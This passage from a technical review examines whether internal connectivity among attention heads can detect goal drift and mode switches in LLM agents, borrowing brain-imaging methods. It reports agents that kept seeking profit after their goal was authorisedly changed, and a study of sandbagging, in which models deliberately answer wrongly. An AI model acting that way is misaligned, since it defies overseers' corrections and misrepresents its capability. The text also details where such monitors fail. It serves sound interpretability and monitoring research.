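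Those models are now old, and newer ones are less prone to drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* reports that, under similar pressure for 30 steps, only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably, while models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to their goal. The main exception is the inherited drift described in the previous section.

One experiment in that paper produces changes that are easier to date. Agents pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote their system prompts to make reducing emissions the goal. Over the next ten steps, the agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit.

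The same edit changes the goal of some models but not others, which makes it useful for testing a detector. A detector that raised an alarm for both groups would be responding to the edited instructions rather than to a new goal. However, this switch is authorized, and an unauthorized switch may look different inside the model.

An agent's actions can also leave its goal unclear. In another experiment, agents had to favor low emissions for a time and then go back to pursuing profit. After reading a history in which GPT-4o mini had failed to switch back properly, many agents put all their new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. *Inherited Goal Drift* counts this as drift. It could equally be poor execution of the right goal, since the agents had identified that goal correctly.

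In the same paper's other test, agents decided the order of patients in a simulated emergency room. They recovered from an inherited history of drift more easily than in the trading task, but many drifted more when they had to return to their main goal after a temporary one. In all of this work, something in the context had already suggested the competing goal. A detector built from these experiments would therefore have no examples of agents adopting a goal of their own accord, which is the kind of switch that worries people most. The researchers also judged goals from actions alone, without recording internal activity.

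### Who decides when a switch happened

Scoring a detector requires labels for the switches. These usually come from another language model, and different models can give different labels. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 rescore 190 answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already scored. The two scores matched for 61% of the answers and were within one point for 94%. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.42.

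The average drift gap was the same under both judges, so their disagreements largely canceled out. In the larger set of sessions, however, the gap varied by judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, it ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, so they disagreed even about whether there was any drift. They did agree on which models drifted more. Such labels can support comparisons between models, but they are too uncertain to establish that a particular session contained a switch.

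Judges can be more reliable when their task is more concrete. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, four language models rated simulated students with ADHD on 18 symptoms from an established questionnaire. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54 over 28 turns. Reliability was 0.90 for a single judge and 0.97 for the average of all four, where 1 is perfect. But the judges could agree and still be wrong, since all four models could share the same mistaken idea of how a student with ADHD talks.

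People agree fairly well on related questions. In *Drift-Bench* (2026), two people sorted 198 replies into five personas, such as rational or spontaneous, and reached a kappa of 0.76. Annotators for *ConvoDrift* (2026) also reached 0.76, on a comparable scale, when marking whether the tone of a conversation changed between formal and casual. In that dataset the user's prompt asks for the change, which makes it easier to spot. People would probably disagree more about unrequested switches. Neither figure measures whether judges agree on when a switch began.

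The moment at which judges place the change also depends on which sign of change they use. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of their persuasive conversations, the models' stated opinions changed in the early rounds, but their choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on.

Even with an agreed sign of change, its timing is imprecise. The onset in Sonnet 4.6 could have come anywhere between steps 5 and 25. The judges of the simulated students rated four turns at a time, so they could only place a change within a four-turn block. If each turn had 200 tokens, a block would contain 800, and the labels would not show whether an alarm came 300 tokens before a switch in the middle of the block or 300 tokens after it.

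## How connectivity is measured inside a transformer

Labels give the approximate time of a mode switch. To test connectivity against those labels, researchers also have to decide how to compute it, and their methods have differed widely so far. They choose which units to treat as nodes (the points of the network), what to record from each node, how to measure dependence between two nodes, and which tokens to use. Some of these choices make a switch impossible to detect.

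### Nodes and signals

Zheng and colleagues call their nodes neurons, but each one is an entry in the residual stream at a single layer. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 768 such entries per layer. Each entry has one value per token, so it gives a time series directly. However, the entries are partly arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the stream's coordinate system and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's output. Doing so would still change the correlations between entries. A correlation between two particular entries may therefore mean little by itself, although a program trained on many correlation matrices from the same model can still use it.

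Attention heads are less arbitrary units, because rotating the residual stream's coordinates doesn't change what each head does. It also doesn't change the length of the vector that a head adds to the stream, which Li and colleagues record. But length doesn't capture direction, so their signal would stay the same if a head that used to steer the model toward caution began to steer it toward flattery just as strongly.

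Researchers can keep the whole vector instead. *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) records each head's query, the vector it uses to score earlier tokens, and averages it over all the tokens of an answer. Averaging keeps the signal's direction but loses its timing. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* uses nodes that are easier to interpret: 16,384 features per layer, extracted from Google's Gemma 3. These nodes could make an alarm easier to explain, but they form about 134 million pairs in every layer.

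### Measures and tokens

The usual measure of dependence is the Pearson correlation, which the example of heads A and B used. If aₜ and bₜ are the activities of two nodes at token t, and ā and b̄ are their means, the formula is:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)²]

The sums run over all the chosen tokens. The value of r depends only on how the two activities rise and fall together, so doubling one node's activity at every token, or adding a constant to it, leaves r unchanged.

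For vectors, one measure is canonical correlation, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each of two heads' vectors and chooses the weights that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this for further pairs of sums. Another option is to predict one head's vectors from those of several others. In *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026), five other heads accounted for as much as 76% of the variance, on average, in a head's keys, the vectors it matches against its queries. Heads therefore overlap a great deal, and the half million pairs of heads in Llama 3.1 8B carry far fewer than half a million separate pieces of information.

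These flexible measures need more data because they search over all possible weighted sums of a head's outputs. Each head in Llama 3.1 8B produces vectors of 128 numbers, so with only a few hundred tokens, the search will find strong correlations by chance.

Studies also differ in what they correlate over. Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues correlate across tokens, while Huang and colleagues correlate across questions, with one reading per head for each question. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, where they compare a model's honest answers with deliberately bad ones.

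| Study | Nodes | Signal | Measure | Computed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Residual stream entries in one layer | Value at each token | Correlation | One passage of 256 to 1,024 tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Attention heads | Length of output at each token | Correlation, with and without correction for a shared signal | 50,000 or 100,000 tokens of mixed text |
| Huang and colleagues | Attention heads | Query vector, averaged over an answer | Canonical correlation | A set of questions |
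| Niyigaba and colleagues | Attention heads | Output vector at the last token of the prompt | Canonical correlation | 400 questions |

A correlation across questions means that two heads respond similarly to the same questions, but it does not show whether they are active at the same moments. Of these four approaches, only Zheng and colleagues' could be applied repeatedly over a single conversation without major changes.

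### Weights, attention patterns and circuits

In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) caution that a network of correlations is not "a literal wiring diagram of the model." The closest thing to one is the model's weights. Li and colleagues use the weights to compute what they call structural connectivity. They multiply the matrix that determines what an earlier head writes by the matrices that determine what a later head reads, and measure the size of the results. A large value means the earlier head could strongly influence the later one. Because the weights stay fixed during a conversation, structural connectivity cannot reveal a mode switch.

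It also predicts functional connectivity poorly. Across pairs of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two measures was 0.075. It was 0.173 in the first third of the layers and 0.011 in the last third.

Functional connectivity links parts of the model, so it also differs from a head's attention pattern, which links positions in the text by recording how much the head reads from each earlier token. Two heads can read from different tokens and still be active at the same moments.

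A causal circuit is a group of components that together produce a particular behavior. To identify one, researchers alter or remove a component's output and observe whether the model's answer changes. Correlations cannot replace this test. Neuroscientists call causal influence effective connectivity, and *A Path Already Walked* (2026) recommends their vocabulary to people who study language models. An alarm for mode switches could rely on correlations alone if they changed reliably whenever the mode did, but the operator would not know why the alarm had gone off.

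### Graph probing

The most extensive evidence that these correlations contain useful information comes from graph probing, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in June 2025 and revised in January 2026. For each model, they computed about 10,000 correlation matrices, one per passage of text. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the model's perplexity on each passage from that passage's matrix alone. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicted the text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

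The probe was trained on 80% of the passages and tested on the rest. Its R², the share of the variation in perplexity that its predictions accounted for, was about 0.85 to 0.91. A probe that used activations instead of correlations reached only about 0.39 to 0.43.

The strongest correlations seem to contain most of this information. In the first version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% to 10% of the correlations in models with 2.8 to 14 billion parameters, and R² still ranged from 0.71 to 0.92. Keeping fewer correlations would help a monitor, because a full matrix for one layer of the largest Pythia model has more than 26 million entries.

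They also set the most strongly connected entries in GPT-2 to zero, which raised perplexity by a factor of up to 263, far more than zeroing weakly connected ones did. In LLaVA, which handles images as well as text, they zeroed 1% of the entries and tested the model on counting objects. Accuracy fell most when they chose the most strongly connected entries, slightly less when they chose the most active ones, and much less when they chose at random. The correlations therefore help locate important entries. But zeroing an entry removes its average activity along with its correlations, and these experiments don't show which loss caused the drop in performance.

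Zheng and colleagues also tested the method on two practical tasks. They used correlations to decide what to prune from a model to make it smaller, and compared this with an established pruning method called WANDA. They also used correlations to detect false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In a related study, Huang and colleagues used connectivity to guide the pruning of six models, which then had up to 20% lower perplexity than models pruned by competing strategies. In another, He and colleagues used correlations to detect hallucinations in three models that take images as input, with accuracies of 79%, 91% and 91%. Probes that used only the average meaning of the words reached 65% to 66%, and probes that used only text length reached 50% to 64%.

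Zheng and colleagues found that they could identify the subject of an exam question better from correlations in Qwen2.5-0.5B than from activations. The average correlation matrices for mathematics and physics were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.98, while both correlated under 0.95 with the matrix for law. A conversation that moved from physics to law could therefore change the model's connectivity without any change of mode, which could cause a false alarm in a monitor. The matrices for even the least similar subjects correlated above 0.9, so most of the matrix stays the same whatever the text is about, and a mode switch may also appear only as a small deviation from this common pattern.

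### Was the comparison with activations fair?

The gap between the two probes may be large because the activation probe left out information in the activations, not because connectivity is a much richer signal than activity. For perplexity, the activation probe used averages, which did not change at all in the example of heads A and B. The correlations can be computed from the full activations but not from their averages. For false answers, the activation probe used only the last token, while the correlations covered many tokens.

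The probe given the matrix also received 383 times as many numbers as the probe given the averages, because each GPT-2 layer has 768 averages but 294,528 pairs of entries.

Passage length could also have helped the correlation probe. Sampling error alone typically gives two unrelated series of independent values a correlation of about 0.06 in either direction over 256 tokens and about 0.03 over 1,024, so matrices from shorter passages look noisier. Shorter passages also tend to have higher perplexity, because the model has less context. A probe could therefore predict perplexity from the noise in a matrix without using any real connectivity. It's unclear how much this mattered, but using passages of equal length would rule it out.

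A fairer baseline would use each entry's average, its variance, and some information about when it was active. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro train probes that can draw on a model's activity at every token and layer. If adding correlations to such a probe still improved its predictions, connectivity would be worth the extra computation. The present comparison shows only that correlations contain information that averages lack.

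It is also unclear how much of that information concerns the model's behavior. Zheng and colleagues found that correlations already predicted perplexity to some extent after only 8 of more than 143,000 training steps, when Pythia-160M's average perplexity was still about 43,000. They take this to mean that useful structure forms early in training. A simpler explanation is that the matrices partly reflect the text itself, such as how common its words are and how often they repeat, since a model that has barely begun training has hardly any behavior to reflect.

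### Transformer connectomics

In November 2026, Li and colleagues applied a wider set of brain-imaging methods to attention heads. To correct for the residual stream that all heads in a layer share, they used partial correlation. They removed the part of each head's activity that was predictable from the length of the stream vector, then correlated what remained.

If r is the correlation between two heads, and p and q are their correlations with the length of the stream, the partial correlation is:

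(r − pq) / √[(1 − p²)(1 − q²)]

For example, if r is 0.7 and p and q are both 0.8, the partial correlation is (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17, so most of the apparent connection came from the stream.

This correction is probably incomplete. The stream in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, and two heads can respond to the same part of it without its overall length changing. Li and colleagues also appear to use the length before any layer has added to the stream, though heads in later layers share much more than that. They still found strong correlations within layers in GPT-2 and a similar Pythia model, which they attribute to the shared stream.

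Li and colleagues then tested whether functional connectivity could recover a known feature of a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads in each layer form groups of four. Heads in the same group have their own queries but share the weights that produce keys and values (the vectors that carry the information a head passes on). They predicted in advance that heads in the same group would be more strongly correlated. The absolute correlations averaged 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups in the same layer.

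A permutation test assigned heads to groups at random 10,000 times. The random differences averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0034, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the observed difference of 0.184. A program that sorted heads into communities by their correlations, without being told the groups, also kept groups together more than chance would predict. On average, 79.5% of the heads in a group ended up in the same community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling.

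Learned structure was harder to recover. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads in GPT-2, with seven roles among them, that help it complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to," where the answer is "Ann." Li and colleagues sorted all of GPT-2's heads into communities using 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, then compared the communities with the seven roles. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the agreement was 0.41 with plain correlations and 0.37 with partial correlations, compared with about 0.17 for randomly shuffled roles.

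The same analysis on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights gave an agreement of only 0.05. The text and architecture were the same, so the difference must come from what GPT-2 had learned. The match with the circuit is far from perfect, but notable because the text was not chosen to exercise this skill.

The framework includes surrogate data for testing correlations between heads. These are artificial data that keep some properties of the real recordings. To create them, the framework splits each head's activity into waves of different frequencies and shifts every wave by a random amount, which preserves each head's own rhythm but removes any coordination between heads. Comparing the real recordings with these surrogates can show that two heads are correlated, but showing that their correlation has changed would require surrogates that preserve the correlation and remove only the change.

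Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish causes, ignores the blocks of artificial neurons, and has so far only confirmed known structure. The main limitation for detecting mode switches is that they compute a single network for the whole collection of text. Grouped heads are also a permanent feature of Llama's design, so finding them does not show that the method would detect a temporary change.

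### Functional networks and fingerprints

Researchers can look for whole groups of units that are active together instead of starting with pairs. Independent component analysis treats the activity of many units as a mixture of a few independent signals and estimates how much each unit contributes to each signal. The units that contribute most to one signal form a functional network.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used this method to extract ten template networks from 100 texts and then looked for similar networks in 100 other texts, one at a time. They did this with news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. Although a fairly modest overlap counted as a match, they found 2,716 matches across all four in GPT-2 but only 19 in the larger ChatGLM3-6B. They suspect that larger models divide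 their processing among more networks, which would take longer texts to separate. If so, a short stretch of conversation may not contain enough data to reveal these networks in a modern model.

Functional networks can also remain stable when a model's behavior changes. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses them as a fingerprint to determine whether one company has copied another's model. The researchers extracted 64 networks from each of two models and compared how their activity rose and fell over the same texts. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the best match had a correlation of 0.95. Training a raw text predictor to be a chat assistant changes its behavior considerably, yet at least one network still responded in almost the same way. This score is the highest of 4,096 comparisons, so other networks may have changed much more. A monitor would have to find those networks and ignore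 the stable ones.

### Honest answers and sandbagging

Niyigaba and colleagues ran the closest existing test of whether connectivity differs between two modes of the same model. They studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Keeping the weights fixed, they gave four models 400 multiple-choice questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly.

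The researchers recorded the output vector of every attention head at the last token before each answer. They used canonical correlation to measure how similarly each pair of heads varied across the 400 questions, and counted the most strongly correlated 25% of pairs as connections. They had already sorted the heads into communities using the model's honest answers to a separate set of questions. For each head, they divided the number of connections to its own community by the number of connections it could have had to all other heads. The table shows the averages for one of the four sorting methods they tried.

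| Model | Honest | Sandbagging | Honest, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 7.02% | 5.94% | 6.87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.15% | 4.74% | 5.07% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.79% | 5.10% | 5.79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.44% | 5.93% | 6.53% |

Connections within communities became 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points rarer under sandbagging, across all four models and all four sorting methods. These 16 comparisons are not fully independent, because the sorting methods all used the same recordings. But even the smallest drop was larger than any change from rewording the honest prompt, which was at most 0.24 points.

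Niyigaba and colleagues also tried five other prompts on Mistral and Qwen, including instructions to answer at random and to refuse. None changed the figure by more than 0.21 points, so the effect does not seem to come from just any change of instructions. One of these prompts gave the model the persona of a knowledgeable teacher and changed the figure by at most 0.12 points. A teacher is close to the ordinary assistant, so a stranger character might have a larger effect, but this result gives no reason to expect that the measure will detect every change of persona.

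Connectivity can therefore differ between two modes of the same model, at least when researchers choose the modes in advance and start the model in one of them. No model switched modes partway through a conversation. The method also takes only one reading per question, at the last token of the prompt. A conversation has one such token per turn, so collecting the same amount of data would take 400 turns before a switch and 400 after it.

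## Tracking connectivity over time

To detect a mode switch partway through a conversation, researchers would have to estimate connectivity repeatedly as the text grows, producing a sequence of correlation matrices instead of one. Brain researchers usually do this with sliding windows. *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity* (Laumann, Snyder and Gratton, 2024) surveyed 204 papers from 2022 and the first half of 2023 and found that 79% used some version of this method.

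### Sliding windows

A window is a stretch of consecutive tokens, and the stride is the number of tokens it moves forward at each step. In the earlier example, heads A and B had a correlation of 0 over the first 20 tokens and 0.8 over the next 20. With a window of 20 tokens and a stride of 5, these 40 tokens yield five windows, with correlations of about 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The measured correlation rises gradually even though the change was sudden, because the three middle windows contain tokens from both sides of the change.

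If a window weights all its tokens equally, one token with extreme activity can make the correlation jump when it enters and again when it leaves. Many researchers therefore use a taper, which gives tokens near the edges less weight but makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If the weights rise in a straight line from zero at one edge to a peak in the middle, then fall the same way to zero at the other edge, 256 tokens give an estimate about as precise as 192 equally weighted ones.

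*Unraveling the Individualized Shared and Distinct Dynamic Functional Connectivity*, a study of autism and fragile X syndrome, shows typical settings for brain scans. Its researchers used tapered windows of 44 seconds and moved them 2 seconds at a time, which gave 169 windows. They then applied the Fisher transformation to each correlation r:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

Correlations near 1 or −1 fluctuate less by chance than correlations near 0, so this formula gives more weight to changes near 1 or −1. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts about seven times as much as a rise from 0 to 0.05.

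The next step is to measure how much the matrix has changed. The simplest way is to subtract one window's values from another's, pair by pair, then square the differences, add them up and take the square root to get a distance. An unusually large distance marks a possible switch.

Researchers can also sort the matrices into recurring states. *Tracking Whole-Brain Connectivity Dynamics in the Resting State* (Allen, Damaraju and colleagues, 2012) applied k-means clustering to scans of 405 young adults. K-means starts with a chosen number of template matrices, assigns each window to the nearest template, replaces each template with the average of its windows, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Some of the resulting states differed strongly from average connectivity. Damaraju (2020) reports that states from a later study coincided with distinct patterns of electrical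 activity in the brain, which is some evidence that they were real. But k-means always returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, whether or not the recording contains distinct states.

The autism study grouped scans of typically developing people into three states, then matched the other participants' windows to those fixed templates. For a language model, the templates could similarly come from earlier conversations. A window in a new conversation that is far from every template might indicate an unfamiliar mode.

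### A detector for 1,024 heads

Suppose a hypothetical, untested detector records all 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B over a conversation of 10,000 tokens, using a window of 256 tokens and a stride of 64. This gives 153 windows, each with 523,776 correlations to estimate from only 262,144 readings, or about two correlations per reading. Li and colleagues computed their single matrix for this model from 49,152 tokens, 192 times as many as in one window.

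This shortage limits the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent patterns of variation it can represent. A matrix for 1,024 heads could have a rank of 1,024, but a window of 256 tokens limits it to 255, because the tokens supply at most 256 patterns and subtracting each head's mean removes one. At least 769 independent combinations of the heads' activity therefore show no variation in the window, although they would almost certainly vary over a longer text. The window also overstates the variance of the other patterns. If all the heads varied independently, every pattern would have a true variance of 1, but the window's estimates would range from about 1 to 9.

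Individual correlations are still usable, each with a typical chance error of about 0.06, but any method that needs the inverse or determinant of the matrix will fail.

One remedy is to average heads in groups. Averaging each set of four Llama heads that share keys and values would reduce 1,024 heads to 256 groups, and 523,776 pairs to 32,640. But a correlation matrix estimated from 256 tokens has a rank of at most 255, so this is still one group too many. Averaging whole layers leaves 32 series and 496 pairs, which 256 tokens can support, but it hides changes among heads in the same layer. If A and B shared a layer, their correlation could rise from 0 to 0.8 and the only trace would be a larger variance in the layer's average, so the detector should track variances as well as correlations. Averaging also cancels out heads that move in opposite directions. Li and colleagues reported the size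 of correlations within groups but not their sign, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

Principal component analysis finds weighted sums of heads that capture as much of the variation as possible. We could extract the top 20 components from a large collection of ordinary text and track only those. For each window, we would then estimate 20 variances and 190 covariances from 5,120 readings. The components are uncorrelated over the ordinary text by construction, so a strong correlation between two of them in a conversation departs from the norm.

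The components that vary most may not matter most for behavior, though. Heads that help produce words of caution might vary little in ordinary text, so the top 20 components could miss a switch that affected only those heads. Extracting new components in every window would not solve this, because the components would then differ between windows and their values could not be compared.

Shrinkage keeps all the heads but pulls the matrix toward a simpler target, such as one in which every correlation is zero:

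R* = (1 − λ)R + λT

Here R is the window's matrix, T is the target and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.2 and a target of zero correlation, a correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.64. The new matrix has full rank, so methods that need its inverse will work. But if λ and T stay fixed, shrinkage doesn't help a detector that only measures distances between windows, because T cancels out when we subtract one matrix from another and every distance shrinks by the same factor. If the software picks a new λ for each window, a change in λ can look like a change in connectivity.

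Comparing windows four steps apart is twice as sensitive to a switch as comparing neighboring windows. Neighboring windows share 192 of their 256 tokens, so even a sudden switch can shift the correlations by only about a quarter of its full size from one window to the next. Windows four steps apart share no tokens, so comparing them can capture the whole change, while the chance error only doubles.

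### Short and long windows

A long window estimates correlations precisely but fills slowly with tokens from the new mode. The table shows this tradeoff for one pair of heads whose correlation rises suddenly from 0. It lists how many tokens after the switch the measured correlation would take, on average, to reach three times its typical chance error. That cutoff is arbitrary, and the calculation assumes that each token is an independent reading.

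| Window (tokens) | Typical chance error | Tokens needed if the correlation rises to 0.8 | Tokens needed if it rises to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 30 | Never reaches the cutoff |
| 256 | 0.06 | 60 | 160 |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 120 | 320 |

The shortest window detects the large change first but misses the small one. The longest window can miss modes that end quickly. If the correlation were 0.8 for only 100 tokens, the value measured over a 1,024-token window would rise to just 0.08, which is below that window's cutoff. The long window would also spread a lasting switch over 1,024 tokens, making it hard to tell when the switch happened. Running several window lengths at once would help, but would also create more opportunities for false alarms.

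In *How Sensitive Are Conventional MEG Functional Connectivity Metrics With Sliding Windows*, Liuzzi, Quinn and colleagues (2019) tested this trade-off on simulated brain recordings, so they knew the true connectivity at every moment. The states lasted 125 milliseconds, 1 second or 3 seconds on average. Sliding windows tracked the true changes poorly when states were very short and better when they lasted longer. In a simulated network of 78 brain regions, only the longer windows recovered the correct patterns, and their length did not necessarily match how long the states lasted. Knowing how long a language model's modes usually last would therefore not be enough to choose a window length.

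The table's figures are also optimistic for language models, because activity at nearby tokens tends to be similar. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measures this similarity, called autocorrelation, and reports that it increases in deeper layers. Much of the autocorrelation comes from features that persist over long stretches of text, since removing those features from the activations reduces it significantly.

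Suppose neighboring readings of each head have a correlation of 0.8, and that this correlation is multiplied by 0.8 with each further token. Then 256 tokens give about as much information as 56 independent ones, and the chance error rises from 0.06 to about 0.13. Deeper layers may therefore need longer windows, which is awkward because slow signals are a natural place to look for a lasting mode.

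### Tokens, sentences and turns

The detector takes one reading per token. Two papers on reasoning, *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) and *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), take one per sentence, and Lu and colleagues averaged their readings over each turn. These longer intervals remove some of the rapid fluctuation that comes with grammar and punctuation, but they give fewer readings for the same amount of text. At 20 tokens per sentence, 256 readings require 5,120 tokens. A conversation of 20 turns gives only 20 readings, and a matrix computed from them has a rank of at most 19.

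Different clocks, such as tokens and sentences, also measure different things. One head might be active on nouns and another on verbs, which would give them a negative correlation across tokens. If both were more active in emotional sentences, their averages per sentence would have a positive correlation. *A Mathematical Framework for EEG Functional Connectivity* (2026) similarly points out that states computed from 2-second and 10-second windows are mathematically different quantities, even when researchers call both dynamic connectivity. A result from one clock or window length may not hold for another.

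A window of 256 tokens will often contain both the user's text and the model's. This can create a correlation between heads that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose two heads vary independently within each kind of text, but both are more active on the user's text, by d standard deviations on average. If the user wrote a share p of the tokens in the window, the correlation is:

r = p(1 − p)d² / [1 + p(1 − p)d²]

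When d is 2, the correlation is 0.5 if half the tokens in the window are the user's and 0 if all of them are the model's. A user who pastes in a long document could therefore change the measured connectivity without changing the model's mode.

Computing correlations only from the tokens the model wrote avoids this problem. But a window may then stretch across several replies, and the detector has no data from when the model reads the user's message, which may be when a switch begins. Alternatively, we could keep all the tokens and subtract each head's mean separately for the user's text and the model's. This removes the effect in the formula, but the correlations between heads may also differ between the two kinds of text. For an agent, we would also have to subtract a separate mean for the results of searches and commands.

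### Methods that work token by token

An edge time series avoids the blurring of a window by leaving out the averaging in a correlation. Let zᵢ(t) be the activity of head i at token t, minus the head's mean and divided by its standard deviation. The edge time series for heads i and j is:

eᵢⱼ(t) = zᵢ(t) × zⱼ(t)

Its average over the whole recording is exactly their correlation. For A and B, it is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so it is +1 on 10 of the first 20 tokens and on 18 of the next 20. A single +1 is weak evidence of a switch, because both stretches contain many of them. A detector would still have to average over several tokens, which reintroduces a kind of window. A live detector would also have to take the means and standard deviations from earlier text, because it has no access to later tokens.

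Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues (2020), in *High-amplitude cofluctuations in cortical activity drive functional connectivity*, computed edge time series from the brain scans of 100 people. They then computed connectivity from only the 5% of moments when the products were largest overall. The result correlated at 0.81 with connectivity over the whole scan, compared with 0.54 for the 5% of moments when the products were smallest.

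It may therefore seem sensible to monitor the overall size of the products. In the same scans, however, that size had a correlation of 0.97 with the overall size of the activity itself. Algebra makes this almost inevitable. Summed over all pairs, the squared products equal:

½[(Σzᵢ²)² − Σzᵢ⁴]

With 1,024 heads, the first term is usually far larger than the second, and it depends only on how far each head is from its own mean. An alarm based on the overall size would therefore be a first-order alarm, even though computing it takes half a million multiplications. Any information specific to connectivity must come from which pairs have large products.

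Co-activation patterns rest on the idea that units coordinate in brief bursts. Researchers select moments of high activity, originally in one chosen brain region, and cluster the activity at those moments instead of clustering correlation matrices. Each pattern is the average of the moments in its cluster:

cₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ z(t)

The sum runs over the nₖ moments in cluster k, and z(t) lists the standardized activity of every unit. According to *A mathematical perspective on edge-centric brain functional connectivity*, early studies found that averaging a few such moments could reproduce the chosen region's connectivity map. *Decomposition of spontaneous brain activity into distinct fMRI co-activation patterns* extended the method to the whole brain and identified at least 30 reproducible patterns.

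A detector could track how often each pattern occurs. For heads A and B, one pattern would be "both high," whose share of tokens rises from 25% to 45% after the switch. But because the detector selects only high activity, it would discard the tokens on which both heads are low, which are equally good evidence that the heads now move together.

### Hidden Markov models and change-point tests

A hidden Markov model assumes that the language model is in one of K unobserved states at each token. The state at token t is sₜ, and the heads' activity is xₜ:

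P(sₜ = j | sₜ₋₁ = i) = aᵢⱼ

xₜ | sₜ = k ~ N(μₖ, Σₖ)

In the first line, the chance of moving to state j depends only on the current state i. If the chance of staying in a state is 0.999, the state lasts 1,000 tokens on average. The second line gives each state a normal distribution with its own means μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ, which contains the variance of every unit and the covariance of every pair. If we force all the states to share the same means, they can differ only in variance and connectivity.

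This method can estimate each state's covariance matrix from all the tokens assigned to that state, even across different conversations, rather than from a single window. *Mixed Membership Models for Time Series* (Fox and Jordan, 2013) describes how several recordings can share a set of states. In one example, sensors record people exercising, and learning what jumping jacks look like in one person's recording makes them easier to identify in another's. Similarly, learning a mode from one conversation might make it easier to recognize in another.

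The basic method must assign every token to an existing state, so a mode that is missing from the library is harder to handle. The method also assumes that tokens within a state are independent of one another. Tokens in text are not, so slow fluctuations could be mistaken for changes of state. Fox and Jordan describe a version in which each reading also depends on earlier ones, which should reduce this problem.

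Change-point tests do not assume that states recur. They ask whether two covariance matrices, one before a possible switch and one after it, fit the data better than a single matrix. For n tokens split after token m, one such test computes:

G(m) = n ln|S| − m ln|S₁| − (n − m) ln|S₂|

S is the covariance matrix for the whole stretch, S₁ and S₂ are the matrices for the two parts, and the vertical bars denote the determinant. For two units with variance 1 and correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r². The test computes G for every possible m and takes the m with the largest G as the estimated time of the switch.

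For A and B, the determinants are 0.84 over all 40 tokens, 1 over the first 20 and 0.36 over the last 20, so G is about 13.5 at the true switch. If nothing had changed and the readings were independent and normally distributed, G at a split chosen in advance would exceed 7.8 only about 5% of the time. This comparison is rough, because A and B have only two levels of activity and searching through every split requires a higher cutoff.

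The test dates a change without needing a fixed window, but it assumes the change is abrupt, so it would assign a single date even to a gradual drift. Both this test and the hidden Markov model would need a reduced or shrunken matrix because, with 1,024 heads and a few hundred tokens on each side, the determinants are zero and their logarithms are undefined.

### Studies of language models

No published study appears to compute windowed or state-based connectivity within a language model's own context, though several come close. Zheng and colleagues call their networks dynamic but compute only one network per passage. *Chaos in reason* (2026) slides windows along a model's internal activity, but it measures how far two similar runs diverge, not how units vary together. The two papers on reasoning do model switches between hidden states, but they define those states by the model's activity,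 not by correlations between its parts.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measures the information that pairs of attention heads in Gemma 3 4B carry through time, but it averages the results over time and prompts. *A Mathematical Framework for EEG Functional Connectivity* proves that any number of different switching patterns can have the same average connectivity, so such an average cannot reveal a switch.

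Ugail and Howard (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-2 medium write 256 tokens at a time and recorded 128 entries of the residual stream across four layers. They filtered each entry's activity to keep waves that repeat every 7 to 20 tokens, and calculated its phase, meaning how far through a wave it was at each token. They measured synchrony across the model at each token by scoring how closely the phases lined up, from 0 to 1.

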